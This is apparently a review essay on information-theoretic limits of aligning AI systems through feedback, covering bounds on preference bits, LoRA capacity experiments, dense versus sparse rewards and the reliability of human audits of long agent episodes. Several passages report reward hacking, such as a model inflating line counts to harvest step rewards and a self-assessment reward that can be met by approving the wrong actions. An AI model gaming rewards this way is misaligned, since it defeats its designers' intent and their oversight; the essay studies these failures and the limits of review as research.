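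Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study strong optimisation without counting bits. They ask how often an agent's valuation of the world can differ from people's before it can be catastrophic. If people regard no state as perfect, one wrongly valued state is enough. In their example, an agent controls two railway switches and agrees with people about three of the four settings, but gives the highest score to the setting that makes two trains crash.

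Twenty switches have about a million settings, so a valuation could value 99.9999% of them correctly and still rank a crash first. This is a worst case, and most single errors would be less harmful. Marklund and colleagues' bound is about averages rather than the worst case, but both papers conclude that limiting optimisation is safer than relying on an accurate objective alone.

Theorem 3 in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* makes the case for this. The agent starts by choosing at random among the policies that look best before anyone knows the environment or the preferences. It then moves towards higher proxy reward, with a penalty for moving away from where it started. The probability of policy π becomes proportional to

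P₀(π) e^(λ f(π)),

where P₀ is the starting distribution, f(π) is the expected proxy reward and λ is the optimisation pressure. At λ = 0, nothing changes. As λ grows, the agent concentrates on the policies with the highest proxy reward.

The theorem shows that for any limit on the number of bits, however low, some proxy within the limit and some λ above zero give a better average result than the contemporary value. The only further condition is that the starting policies sometimes differ in true value. Marklund and colleagues call this "Goldilocks' Law".

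The proof uses a proxy equal to a small multiple of the true reward plus a lot of random noise. The noise has no preferred direction, so a slight increase in λ improves the average result. The initial rate of improvement is proportional to how much the true value varies among the starting policies. Suppose there are two acceptable policies, worth 0.6 and 0.4, and a signal identifies the better one 60% of the time. The signal carries only 0.03 bits, but following it raises the average value from 0.50 to 0.52. This works because both policies are acceptable to begin with.

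Labs already limit optimisation in similar ways, by penalising a model for moving too far from its pretrained version and by stopping training early. But the theorem can't be used to calculate how much optimisation is safe or how large the gain will be. It also applies only if the proxy's errors are random. If reviewers consistently prefer longer answers, for example, even a little optimisation may make the model worse. Limiting optimisation also reduces what a very capable agent can achieve, which is why Marklund and colleagues look for another solution.

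### Learning preferences along the way

The paper also proposes continuing to update the objective while the agent works. The designer can comment on what the agent does, and the agent can ask questions when it is uncertain and learn about preferences from the environment. The paper doesn't analyse this mathematically, but the toy case suggests how many bits it could save.

A fixed objective has to cover a million lists of outcomes, though only one list will be attainable. An agent that could ask questions would first find out which list that is, then propose outcomes from it until the designer approved one. If 1 in 100 outcomes is safe, this takes about 100 answers on average, which together carry about 8 bits. The approved outcome is certain to be safe, whereas the 2.3 million bits gave only a 50% chance of safety.

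This saving depends on the designer answering correctly before the agent acts. A proposed outcome may be at least as long as an episode, and even a small rate of mistaken approvals matters because 99 of the 100 outcomes are unsafe. If the designer wrongly approved 1% of unsafe outcomes, about half of the approved outcomes would be unsafe. The agent also has to recognise when to ask, and people have limited time to answer.

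The designer may be learning too. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a system that watches a person who is still learning how to act well and tries to infer what the person wants. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, they prove guarantees for some methods and show that no guarantee is possible for others. Someone who reviews an agent's work in an unfamiliar field is similarly still learning, so their early answers may reflect inexperience as much as preference.

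### Two other limits

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, starts from the person who gives the feedback. What people want first becomes a judgement in someone's mind, and the judgement then becomes a label or a comment. By the data processing inequality, the total capacity C is at most the smaller of the two stages' capacities. Suppose there are K equally likely targets, each with its own right response, and any wrong response counts as a complete failure. Cao's bound is then

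failure rate ≥ 1 − (C + 1) / log₂ K.

With a million possible targets, log₂ K is about 20. Feedback with a capacity of 4 bits leaves a failure rate of at least 75%, and reducing it to 10% requires at least 17 bits. The number of bits required grows with the logarithm of the number of possible targets, so doubling the number of targets adds at most one bit.

Cao concludes that more labels alone can't overcome this limit. But in the proof, the learner responds to one piece of feedback about one target, and each training example has its own target. When all the labels concern the same unchanging wishes, the limit is permanent only if the errors are systematic, as with Rodriguez Dominguez's floor.

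The paper also gives an upper limit on the error, based on the same capacity. This limit is less useful because the part that depends on capacity exceeds 1 once C is above about 2.9 bits, and a failure rate can't exceed 1. Cao doesn't estimate the capacity of real reviewers and lists this as future work.

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, measures communication instead. A group of N agents, some human and some AI, have to agree on M objectives. They agree when each pair's estimates of the expected score on each objective differ by at most ε, with high probability. Nayebi proves that in the hardest cases, the number of bits they exchange must grow at least in proportion to

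M N² log(1/ε).

For one person and one AI system with 100 objectives and a tolerance of 0.01, the expression comes to about 2,700, times a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. A tighter tolerance adds little, but each new objective adds as much as the one before, so Nayebi recommends choosing a short list of values instead of trying to encode them all.

For a narrower class of protocols, in which each message changes beliefs only gradually, the bound includes the number of possible situations per objective. With a million situations and a large initial disagreement (0.5 on Nayebi's scale), the bound in the same example rises to about 200 million. This is again a worst case, and people and AI systems that already share most of their beliefs would need much less.

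Nayebi assumes that everyone is rational and honest, which makes the lower bounds more convincing, since real communication is harder. With limited computing power, agreement can take far longer. In one example with two agents and a single objective, the upper limit for a particular method is more steps than there are atoms in the universe, though this doesn't prove that agreement has to take that long. Agreement also doesn't guarantee safety, because an agent may agree with people about how good an action is and still do something else.

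| Result | What it limits | What raises the requirement | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marklund and colleagues | Bits about preferences in a fixed objective | Low attainability | Different outcomes, or groups of outcomes, have unrelated values |
| Cao | Success when acting on limited feedback | More possible targets | Repeated feedback doesn't add information about the same target |
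| Nayebi | Bits exchanged before agents agree | More objectives and more agents | The beliefs and objectives are the hardest possible |

Longer episodes affect the three limits differently. They make any exact outcome less attainable, which raises Marklund and colleagues' minimum unless nobody cares about the extra details. They can also increase the number of situations in Nayebi's stronger bound. Length has no direct effect in Cao's formula, but a reviewer who has to judge a million tokens may well miss more, which would lower the capacity C.

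## Training experiments with sparse and dense feedback

If an outcome reward carries at most one bit per episode, reinforcement learning should need very little room in a model's weights. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on called an adapter. In place of each weight matrix W, the model uses

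W′ = W + γBA,

where γ is a constant, B is a tall, thin matrix and A is a short, wide one. The rank is the number of columns in B, which equals the number of rows in A. At rank 1, a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16.8 million entries, but its adapter has only 8,192.

### Adapters with 3 million parameters and with 13

The lab trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on two sets of mathematics problems and rewarded only correct final answers. Training rank-1 adapters reached the same peak accuracy as training all 8 billion weights. In a larger run with Qwen3-8B on harder problems, adapters of different sizes and full training improved along almost identical curves. But in supervised training, where the model learns to reproduce given texts, small adapters kept up only at first, and the smaller the adapter, the sooner it fell behind.

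The mathematics run had about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, so the rewards supplied at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for this model has about 3 million parameters. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, trained on 5.3 million attempts, and the lab predicts that a low-rank adapter would have been enough for that run too. *Tina* used LoRA to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model to reason. The resulting model matched and sometimes beat other reinforcement-learning models built on the same base.

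These results fit the bit bound, but they don't measure how much the models learned. Thinking Machines Lab cites earlier work that found networks can store about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, the rank-1 adapter could hold about 6 million bits, 19 times what the rewards could supply. Rank 1 would still have worked even if training had filled most of that space with accidental details of the model's own attempts. The lab also describes its count of reward bits as an upper limit.

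A tighter estimate requires shrinking the adapter until performance suffers, as Morris and colleagues did in their 13-parameter study. Their adapter, TinyLoRA, uses fixed random matrices and trains only the few numbers that set how much of each to add. All the layers can share the same numbers, so the adapter can have as few as one parameter.

Training only 13 parameters raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. Thirteen 16-bit parameters hold 208 bits. Training involved about 90,000 attempts (7,500 problems, four attempts each, three passes through the data), so everything the model kept from those attempts and their verdicts fit into 208 bits. This gives an upper limit on the information that training stored in the weights, which the rank-1 experiment could not provide.

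The size of the gain is less certain. Elsewhere the same paper lists the untrained model at 88.2% on these problems, a figure it takes from other researchers, and at 91.8% after training 13 parameters on harder ones. The two starting points probably differ in prompts or in how the tests read answers, so some of the rise from 76% may be the model learning to present its answers properly. The average over six mathematics tests is better evidence:

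| Parameters trained | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 53.2 |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2 |

Two thirds of the gain from full training therefore fits into 26 bytes.

Supervised training on worked solutions did much worse at these sizes, scoring 83% on the grade-school problems with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. Reinforcement learning scored 91% with the same 13 parameters, so limited capacity can't be the whole explanation. Morris and colleagues' explanation is that supervised training has to reproduce every token of a solution, including wording that doesn't matter, and doesn't separate the useful features from the rest. Rewards show which features go with success.

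Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and needed only a change of style, such as writing longer solutions. Two of their findings support this. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters than smaller ones to get most of the gain, and Qwen models needed about ten times fewer than Llama models, possibly because Qwen's pretraining included similar problems. Llama hardly improved with fewer than five parameters. All the experiments were on mathematics, so we can infer little from the 208-bit figure about how many bits a model would need to learn a skill it lacks.

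### Steering tasks towards a 50% pass rate

The entropy formula H(p) also predicts that verdicts teach most when the model passes about half the time. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, tested a way of keeping it there. Their model makes eight attempts at each task, and the method depends on how many succeed:

- With no successes or eight, all the rewards are equal and the algorithm discards the group.
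- With one or two successes, the model gets eight new attempts that start partway through a successful one.
- With six or seven successes, the new attempts start partway through a failed one, and the model has to recover.
- With three to five successes, the group goes into training as it is.

A controller adjusts the length of the replayed part to bring the pass rate of the new attempts near 50%. Training updates the model only on the tokens it writes after the replayed part. The extra signal comes from the model's earlier attempts and the automatic tests, so no person or stronger model is involved.

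On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with tests, Qwen3-14B reached the ordinary method's best score after 170 training steps instead of 300, and in 66 hours instead of 133. Its own best score was 29.5%, compared with 27.4% for the ordinary method. Qwen3-32B matched the ordinary method, within the noise of repeated evaluations, after 290 steps instead of 410. The gains were mostly in speed. Some of the time saved here came from not having to generate the replayed parts.

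A comparison of variants on mathematics with Qwen3-4B gives more detail:

| Variant | Mixed groups per step | Mean pass rates after replay | Steps to converge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 66.0 | – | 211 |
| Adjusted replay, hard tasks only | 71.9 | 0.48 to 0.49 | 186 |
| Fixed replay of half the attempt | 85.1 | 0.36 to 0.65 | 131 |
| Adjusted replay, hard and easy tasks | 80.2 | 0.46 to 0.52 | 110 |

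A mixed group contains both passes and failures. The fixed variant had the most mixed groups but was slower than the fully adjusted one, which suggests that a pass rate close to 50% has some value beyond producing mixed groups.

Training improved in the direction the entropy argument predicts, but the size of the improvement is harder to explain. Moving a task from one success in eight attempts to four in eight raises the entropy per attempt from 0.54 bits to 1 bit. But pass rates of 0.36 and 0.65 already give about 0.94 and 0.93 bits, so the fixed variant lost very little information and still took 19% more steps than the adjusted one. Each variant was trained only once, so that difference could be chance.

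The experiment supports aiming for a 50% success rate, but it can't show that entropy is the reason, because several other quantities also peak there. For example, the training algorithm learns by contrasting successes with failures, and eight attempts give 16 success-failure pairs when four succeed but only 7 when one does. Replay also leaves fewer new steps between the start of an attempt and its verdict, which should make credit assignment easier. The controller met its target only on average, and about 27% of replayed groups still had the same result on all eight attempts, compared with 51% of ordinary groups.

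### Large gains in few steps

Reinforcement learning often improves a language model within tens of training steps, which seems strange given how little information it gets. In his essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, Beren Millidge describes strong gains after as few as ten steps and says that achieving anything in ten steps of pretraining is basically impossible.

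The amount of information in those steps explains part of the puzzle. Each step in Zhu and colleagues' software runs used 64 tasks with eight attempts each. At up to one bit per attempt, ten steps supplied up to 5,120 bits, about 25 times what a 13-parameter adapter can hold. If a change as small as that adapter can be useful, ten steps could supply enough information to specify it.

Millidge's own answer has three parts: the bits are few, they are aimed at the task, and the pretrained model is already strong. The aim matters because pretraining adjusts the model to predict every token, and most of those adjustments are noise for any particular task because they have nothing to do with completing it. Millidge compares reinforcement learning's more targeted adjustments to lowering the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) late in pretraining, which also cuts noise and leads to a sudden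 improvement in predicting text in general. In reinforcement learning, the same sort of improvement is concentrated on the rewarded tasks, which would explain why models trained this way are so uneven.

The third part explains why reinforcement learning used to be slow. Agents that learned Atari games from scratch had to learn everything from rewards, including how to interpret images, so they needed enormous amounts of play. A language model needs only a small correction. Labs now often add a "mid-training" stage on examples that resemble the target tasks. In Millidge's account, this raises the pass rate high enough for rewards to be informative and reduces the number of bits rewards have to supply.

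Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) supports the point about noise. The lab had Qwen3-32B answer a large set of chat prompts and then trained the model on its own answers. On average, such data should leave a model unchanged. But each batch differs slightly from the average by chance, and the model got worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate.

Millidge also points out that supervised training on a model's own successful attempts works less well than reinforcement learning, but this is weaker evidence. He argues that counting bits per token would predict the opposite, but a correct count would not, because selecting the successful attempts uses the same verdicts as reinforcement learning, so both methods get at most H(p) bits from the judge per attempt. Reinforcement learning also learns from the failures, which may be why it works better.

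Millidge calls the account speculative and proposes no experiment, but it could be tested. Researchers could invent a small programming language, include different amounts of text about it in pretraining, and see how many verdicts each model then needs to learn to use it. If Millidge is right, models that saw less text should need more verdicts and a larger adapter. Researchers could also run reinforcement learning and supervised training on the same attempts and measure how much of each update raises the pass rate. If the account is correct, that share should be larger for reinforcement learning.

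Both tests would need a control with random rewards. When Mao and colleagues rewarded models by coin toss, some of them also improved, so a quick gain doesn't prove that the model learned anything from the verdicts. Millidge also assumes that the reward measures exactly what people want, which leaves out the harder case where the model has to learn what its designers want.

### Denser rewards in a small test

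*Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a blog post, compares sparse and dense feedback by training a small neural network to memorise a random number between 1 and N. Depending on the type of feedback, the network sees the number, is told whether each guess is right, or gets a reward that rises as the guess gets closer.

| N | Episodes when shown the answer | Episodes with verdicts | Episodes with closeness rewards |
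|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 19 | 7,004 |
| 100 | 2 | 129 | over 10,000 |
| 500 | 2 | 599 | over 10,000 |

For a random guess, the bit formulas predict that learning from verdicts takes about 7, 82 and 430 times as many episodes as learning from the answer in the three cases. The measured ratios were about 10, 65 and 300, roughly as predicted. The closeness reward performed by far the worst, even though it can carry more bits than a verdict. The author attributes this to the network settling on answers that earn partial credit. In a similar test, a language model reached the goal in only 3 of 120 runs, so the result may not carry over to larger models.

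In the best-known early work on process supervision, Uesato and colleagues (2022) and Lightman and colleagues (2023) had people mark individual steps in solutions to mathematics problems as right or wrong. They then trained reward models, called process reward models, on those marks. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Harnessing Uncertainty* that this is hard to extend to agents because human labelling is prohibitively expensive, automatically generated labels are noisy, and the correct step in an interactive task is often unclear. Most recent experiments get their dense signal from other sources.

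### A teacher's score for every token

In on-policy distillation, the signal comes from a stronger model. The student writes a solution, and the teacher calculates how likely it would have been to write each of the same tokens. The reward for a token is

log P(token | teacher) − log P(token | student),

so the student loses reward where it was much more likely than the teacher to write what it did. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan, the student treated it as plain arithmetic and forgot that ice melts. The teacher's scores penalised the words that began the wrong line of thought. They hardly penalised the wrong answer itself, which followed predictably from what came before. That is just the kind of credit assignment a final verdict can't provide.

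In its most direct comparison, the lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base by reinforcement learning on mathematics for 70 steps, then used the trained model to teach a fresh copy of the original. The copy reached its teacher's level in fewer than 10 steps, and the lab estimates that this took 50 to 100 times less computation. The number of steps fell only seven- to tenfold, and as with *SRPO*, this was far less than the increase in the feedback's capacity.

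The comparison also leaves out the teacher's own training. Everything useful the teacher could pass on came from the original model and the verdicts in those 70 steps. Distillation let the student learn this much faster, but only after the teacher had been trained. The lab describes reinforcement learning as spending most of its computation searching for good strategies, which are then easy to teach.

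In another test, the student trained on a single mathematics problem, making 5,120 attempts over 20 steps, and roughly matched the teacher on a competition it hadn't trained on. One problem can't teach much mathematics, so the student probably picked up the teacher's general way of working. This fits Morris and colleagues' idea that training on mathematics mostly changes style.

More scores from a teacher model don't help if they contain no new information for the student. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that distillation works only if the teacher and student reason in compatible ways and the teacher has abilities that the student's training didn't cover, so a higher test score alone is not enough. In one experiment, teachers with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters from the same family were indistinguishable to the student.

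### Three densities with one algorithm

Gernitis, in *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a Stanford student project from 2026, compared sparse and dense rewards directly. If denser rewards put more information into a model, they should need larger adapters. Gernitis trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics with the same algorithm and three kinds of reward:

- an outcome reward, from a program that compared the final answer with the answer key
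- a reward for each step, from a process reward model that had learned without human labels and didn't see the answer key
- a reward for each token, from the larger Qwen3-8B as teacher

Each reward was tried three times with each of five adapter sizes and three times with full training, for 54 runs in all. The untrained model solved 37.5% of the test problems.

| Reward | Rank-1 adapter | Full training |
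|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 55.0% | 55.3% |
| Each step (at its peak) | 46.7% | 48.3% |
| Each token | 42.7% | 42.0% |

A rank-1 adapter was enough in every case. Gernitis concludes that adapters are limited by training dynamics rather than by the information in the reward. But the experiment may not have supplied enough information to fill even the smallest adapter. Each run had only 1,600 attempts, so the outcome rewards supplied at most 1,600 bits. A rank-1 adapter for a model of this size has roughly a million parameters and can store about 2 million bits. The teacher scored at most 2.5 million tokens, and it would have agreed with the student on many of them. A fairer test would use much more data or adapters as small as those of Morris and colleagues. The test set also had only 100 problems, so differences of a few points mean little.

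The ranking of the rewards is more informative, because the sparsest reward, the only one that measured correctness, gave the best results. The teacher's scores measured resemblance to the teacher, whose solutions averaged about 3,200 tokens, while the student was limited to 1,536. This mismatch may be why distillation did so much worse here than in Thinking Machines Lab's experiment, where the teacher was a trained version of the student.

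With step rewards, accuracy peaked between training steps 20 and 40 and then fell to about zero at every adapter size. The algorithm added up the rewards for all the remaining steps in a solution and counted every new line as a step, so the model could get more reward by writing more lines. The updates first became unusually large, and then the solutions grew longer until the model reached its length limit without giving an answer. A length penalty or a better way of dividing solutions into steps might have prevented this.

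### Step rewards for agents

An agent can also supply its own step rewards. In *Utilizing and Calibrating Hindsight Process Rewards via Reinforcement with Mutual Information Self-Evaluation* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a language model reviewed a finished episode and marked each action as helpful or unhelpful. The tasks were cooking in a simulated house, simple science experiments and online shopping. The environments also gave points for completing parts of a task, but most actions earned none.

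The model's marks of its own actions were biased. In the cooking game, it approved 81% of its checks of what it was carrying, and a model trained on those marks spent 24% of its actions on such checks. To correct this, Yao and colleagues added a reward for accurate self-assessment, which compares the share of actions approved with the share of available points the agent earned. The reward is highest when the two shares differ by no more than 0.1 and lowest when they differ by 0.6 or more.

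With Llama-3-8B, the average success rate on unseen tasks was 23.1% before training and 22.3% after training on the environment's points alone. Adding the model's own marks raised the rate to 27.4%, and correcting those marks raised it to 30.5%. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 38.3% without this training.

Unlike the marks, the correction adds outside information, which comes from the environment's points. But it checks only the total, so a model that approves the right number of actions would still get the full reward even if they were the wrong actions.

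Wang and colleagues use even less feedback. Their method takes the verdict on the whole episode and divides it unevenly among the steps, according to how confident the model was at each one. They prove that ordinary updates tend to be smaller where a model is more confident, so a confident, correct step is barely reinforced. Their method enlarges the updates from confident steps and reduces those from uncertain ones. It also adds a small bonus for actions after which the model is more confident about what to do next. They report substantial gains in web shopping, household tasks and online research. All the extra signal comes from the model's own probabilities, so it helps only to the extent that confidence indicates which steps mattered.

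A third approach gets more out of the answer key. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *InfoMem*, trained an agent that reads a long document in pieces and keeps a short memory of up to 1,024 tokens, then answers a question from memory. Two agents can both answer correctly when one has kept clear evidence and the other a clutter of irrelevant facts. To tell them apart, the method measures how much the memory M raises the model's probability of the right answer y to the question x:

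(1/|y|) × [log P(y | x, M) − log P(y | x)],

where |y| is the answer's length in tokens. Only correct attempts receive this extra reward.

| Test | Before training | Outcome reward only | With the memory reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a collection of documents | 14.6 | 16.4 | 19.5 |
| Questions about long conversations | 5.6 | 10.0 | 12.8 |
| Finding facts in long texts | 13.3 | 34.7 | 36.8 |

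The answer key already existed in this case. An ordinary verdict reduces it to one bit, while the new reward uses the answer's full text, so it can carry more information about the same answer without new labelling. The reward is still a single number for the whole episode and doesn't show which piece of reading went wrong. Han and colleagues also used a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and trained it on only 512 examples.

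### Training on written feedback

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* tests whether a model can learn from written criticism that won't be available when the model is later used. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers a question, reads a criticism of its answer and tries again. One method trains the model to give the improved second answer on its first try, and the other trains it to predict the criticism.

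| Task | Before training | Rewards only | Trained on improved answers | Trained to predict criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (who is lying) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest-path puzzles | 3.4% | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Mathematics | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |

The gains were largest where the model began with a very low pass rate and verdicts carried little information. This fits the entropy argument, but the paper's explanation is that the training puzzles closely resembled the test puzzles, while the training mathematics problems did not closely resemble the test problems.

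Simply showing the model the criticism during ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to use the criticism, but hardly improved its first answers to the two puzzles, which it gave without criticism. The method based on improved answers did worse when the researchers replaced the criticism with one sentence indicating only whether the answer was correct.

The critic was Qwen3-235B, which has about 30 times as many parameters as the learner, so it could supply information the learner didn't have. This is probably one reason the gains were larger than in Ye and colleagues' experiments, where the coach could be a frozen copy of the model being trained, although the tasks also differed. The critic also had only short answers to read, whereas a person commenting on a million-token episode first has to find the steps worth commenting on.

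## What people find when they review long episodes

An episode of a million tokens is about 750,000 words, which would take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reviewers therefore have to skim, search or rely on summaries. Most of the evidence on how well they do comes from studies in which people annotated finished episodes, usually to create tests for AI judges.

### How long a review takes

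For *TRAIL* (2025), Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues had four people with software debugging experience mark the errors in 148 agent episodes. The raw logs averaged 287,000 tokens for research questions and 617,000 for bug fixes. A first pass took about 30 minutes per research question and 40 per bug fix, and four rounds of checking brought the totals to about 110 and 120 minutes. Reading all of the average bug-fixing log in 40 minutes would require 46 times ordinary reading speed. Agent logs often repeat earlier text with every call to the model, which probably saved the annotators some reading, but they must also have skipped a lot of other text.

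Annotators recorded 841 errors, nearly six per episode. Checkers later changed 5% to 6% of the log entries they re-examined, which suggests consistent labelling. But the checkers started from the first annotator's labels, so they could easily have missed the same errors.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, asked three experts to explain 184 failures by teams of cooperating agents (the Who&When dataset). For each failure, the experts named the agent responsible and the decisive error, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success. This took 84.3 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure. The experts sometimes had to visit a website themselves to find out whether it lacked a fact or the agent had overlooked it. Each expert marked between 15% and 30% of their labels as uncertain.

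Six other experts drew up MAST, a catalogue of 14 kinds of failure in teams of agents, from 200 records that averaged over 15,000 lines. Three of them labelled the same 15 records and reached a high kappa of 0.88, though they were naming kinds of failure, not searching for a particular step. In *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), six experts answered three yes-or-no questions about each of 1,302 episodes on websites: whether the agent succeeded, whether it risked side effects, and whether it kept repeating itself. A second annotator relabelled some of the episodes and agreed with the first about success 89.3% of the time.

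Several studies cover longer episodes. In *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), six graduate students reviewed 1,128 episodes of up to 100 steps, in which agents operated websites, phones and desktop computers. Three students judged each episode independently, and senior researchers settled the 282 on which they disagreed. The whole project took about 800 hours. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) reports 212.5 hours for 850 reviews of computer recordings with a median length of 121 steps. That is exactly 15 minutes per review, so the figure may be a standard allowance rather than a measurement. In *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 22 computer science students looked for the error behind each of 1,140 failed episodes. These episodes averaged 156 steps, compared with 22 steps in Who&When.

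| Study | Episodes | Length | Labels per review | Minutes per review | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TRAIL* | 148 | 287,000 or 617,000 tokens | About 6 errors, 4 scores | 30–40 | Checkers changed 5–6% of entries |
| Who&When | 184 | 22 steps | Agent and step | 27 | 15–30% of labels uncertain |
| *AgentRewardBench* | 1,302 | – | 3 yes-or-no answers | – | 89% on success |
| *OSReward* | 1,128 | Up to 100 steps | 1 verdict, with reasons | 14 | 83% on success |
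| *AgentHorizon* | 850 | 121 steps | 1 verdict | 15 | – |
| *LongRCA Bench* | 1,140 | 156 steps | Agent and step | – | 40% on the exact step |

The 14 minutes for *OSReward* include the senior researchers' time. In these studies, reaching a verdict takes about 15 minutes, and finding an error takes about twice as long, even when the episode is short.

### Judging success and finding the cause

People mostly agree on whether an episode succeeded. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), second annotators agreed with the first on 89% to 99% of episodes, depending on the agent.

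However, some failures are easy to overlook. The people who made the recordings for *AgentHorizon* wrote pairs of similar instructions and recorded themselves carrying out each one. The researchers then swapped the recordings, so that each showed competent work on the wrong request. One 115-step recording is paired with an instruction to make a logo with a triangle, but the person draws a pentagon, then recolours and exports it correctly. Even the unswapped recordings were hard to confirm, and reviewers excluded 327 of the 850 (38%) because of concerns they could not resolve.

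Agreement is much lower on where a failure began. In *LongRCA Bench*, annotators marked the earliest serious error that the agent never repaired. Pairs of annotators chose the same step 40.3% of the time and came within five steps of each other 50.3% of the time, but 38.1% of pairs were more than 20 steps apart. In the final labels, the error came a median of 48 steps before the episode ended. For example, one travel-planning agent mistook a nightly room price for the price of two nights, and later checks corrected a different budget mistake but not this one.

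These studies can't directly measure how often people find the true cause of a failure, because nobody knows it independently of the annotators. If two annotators err independently and rarely choose the same wrong step, 40% agreement means that each is right about 63% of the time, because 0.63 × 0.63 is about 0.4. If they often make the same mistakes, the real figure is lower. The annotators also knew that every episode had failed and had AI-written summaries to help them navigate, so their job was easier than that of an auditor who doesn't know whether anything went wrong.

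Other studies also found moderate agreement. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three experienced developers reached a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to kappa) of 0.72 on which agent was responsible and 0.64 on which step. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people inspected each of 1,373 steps from 50 failed episodes and agreed on whether a step was wrong with a kappa of 0.538. The study counted a step as an error only if all three people marked it as one. This rule excludes doubtful cases but also misses real errors. If each person independently notices 80% of errors, all three notice the same error only 51% of the time.

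Some disagreement may not be error. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts labeled every step of 289 episodes and disagreed on the failing step in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, an analyst who thinks the agents should have searched the web first blames an early step, while another who considers it acceptable to start by writing code blames a later one. The paper concludes that many failures have several reasonable explanations, and that tests with a single right answer make AI tools look worse than they are.

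The quality control in *LongRCA Bench* gives some reason to doubt that this explains most of the disagreement. Two experts rechecked the original evidence in disputed cases, and the final check excluded only 60 of 1,200 episodes for ambiguity, invalid labels or weak support. But the experts may have imposed one reading where several were possible. If the designers have never said which way of working they prefer, a label on a step partly records the reviewer's preference, so it carries less information about the target than its precision suggests.

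An episode's outcome is also a poor guide to the quality of its individual steps. *CUARewardBench* (2025) includes bad actions from successful episodes and good actions from failed ones. It largely leaves out redundant actions, because annotators found them much harder to identify reliably. *Annotrace* (2026), which presents a tool for labelling individual steps, gives the example of a team of agents that wastes eight search cycles before answering a question correctly. Judging only the answer would miss those wasted cycles.

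### Labels and bits per hour

*OSReward* reports enough detail to estimate how much information reviewers supply in an hour. Three verdicts on each of 1,128 episodes make 3,384 verdicts, or 4.2 per hour over the 800 hours. Turning these into bits takes four assumptions:

1. Success and failure are equally likely. The final labels were 43% successes and 57% failures, which is close enough.
2. Reviewers err independently and equally often in both directions.
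3. Their error rate is known. Agreement of 83.3% between pairs implies an error rate of 9.2% under the second assumption.
4. Every verdict is about a different episode.

By the capacity formula for noisy labels, each verdict carries at most 0.56 bits, or 2.4 bits per hour of review. A reviewer who worked 2,000 hours a year at this pace would supply about 4,700 bits, equivalent to 590 characters of plain text. Even reviewers who never made mistakes would supply only 4.2 bits per hour. The first round of labelling must have been somewhat faster than the pace used here, since the 800 hours also include the senior researchers' work.

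The fourth assumption was false in this study. Three verdicts on the same episode carry 0.88 bits together, compared with 1.67 bits for verdicts on three different episodes, so the reviewers supplied about 1.2 bits per hour. The repeated verdicts did make the labels more reliable, which is necessary for a test of AI judges.

When failures are rare, the first assumption matters more. If an agent fails 1% of the time and reviewers are still wrong 9.2% of the time, their verdicts carry about 0.11 bits per hour. In *AgentHorizon*, all 850 reviews of swapped recordings confirmed the label the researchers expected. Those 212.5 hours of review made the labels more trustworthy, but assuming that every swap worked would have produced the same labels.

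Reviewers can supply more than verdicts. The students in *OSReward* also wrote their reasons and classified the failures. A label that marks one step out of 156 can carry up to 7.3 bits. If annotators are right 63% of the time and their mistakes are spread evenly over the other steps, it carries about 3.7 bits, over six times as much as a verdict. At 27 minutes per failure, as in Who&When, that would be 8 bits per hour, though longer episodes probably take more time. People agree less about steps than about success, but their step labels may still be more informative than their verdicts.

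### What random audits can establish

Audits can also show how often an agent fails, even if they teach it nothing. If a fraction f of episodes is faulty, the chance that n random audits find no fault is (1 − f)ⁿ, assuming that reviewers notice every fault. Setting this to 5% gives

f ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 500 clean audits, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is therefore 0.6%. If the true rate were higher than that, a clean run of 500 would happen less than 5% of the time.

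For an agent that runs a million episodes a month, a limit of 0.6% still allows 6,000 faulty ones. Random audits are also unlikely to find rare faults. If one episode in 10,000 has a fault, 500 audits have only a 4.9% chance of finding one. A 95% chance would require about 30,000 audits. At 4.2 audits per hour, that is 7,100 hours, or three and a half years of full-time work for one reviewer.

If reviewers notice only a fraction s of the faults, the limit rises to 3/(sn), and the chance of finding the rare fault falls almost in proportion to s.

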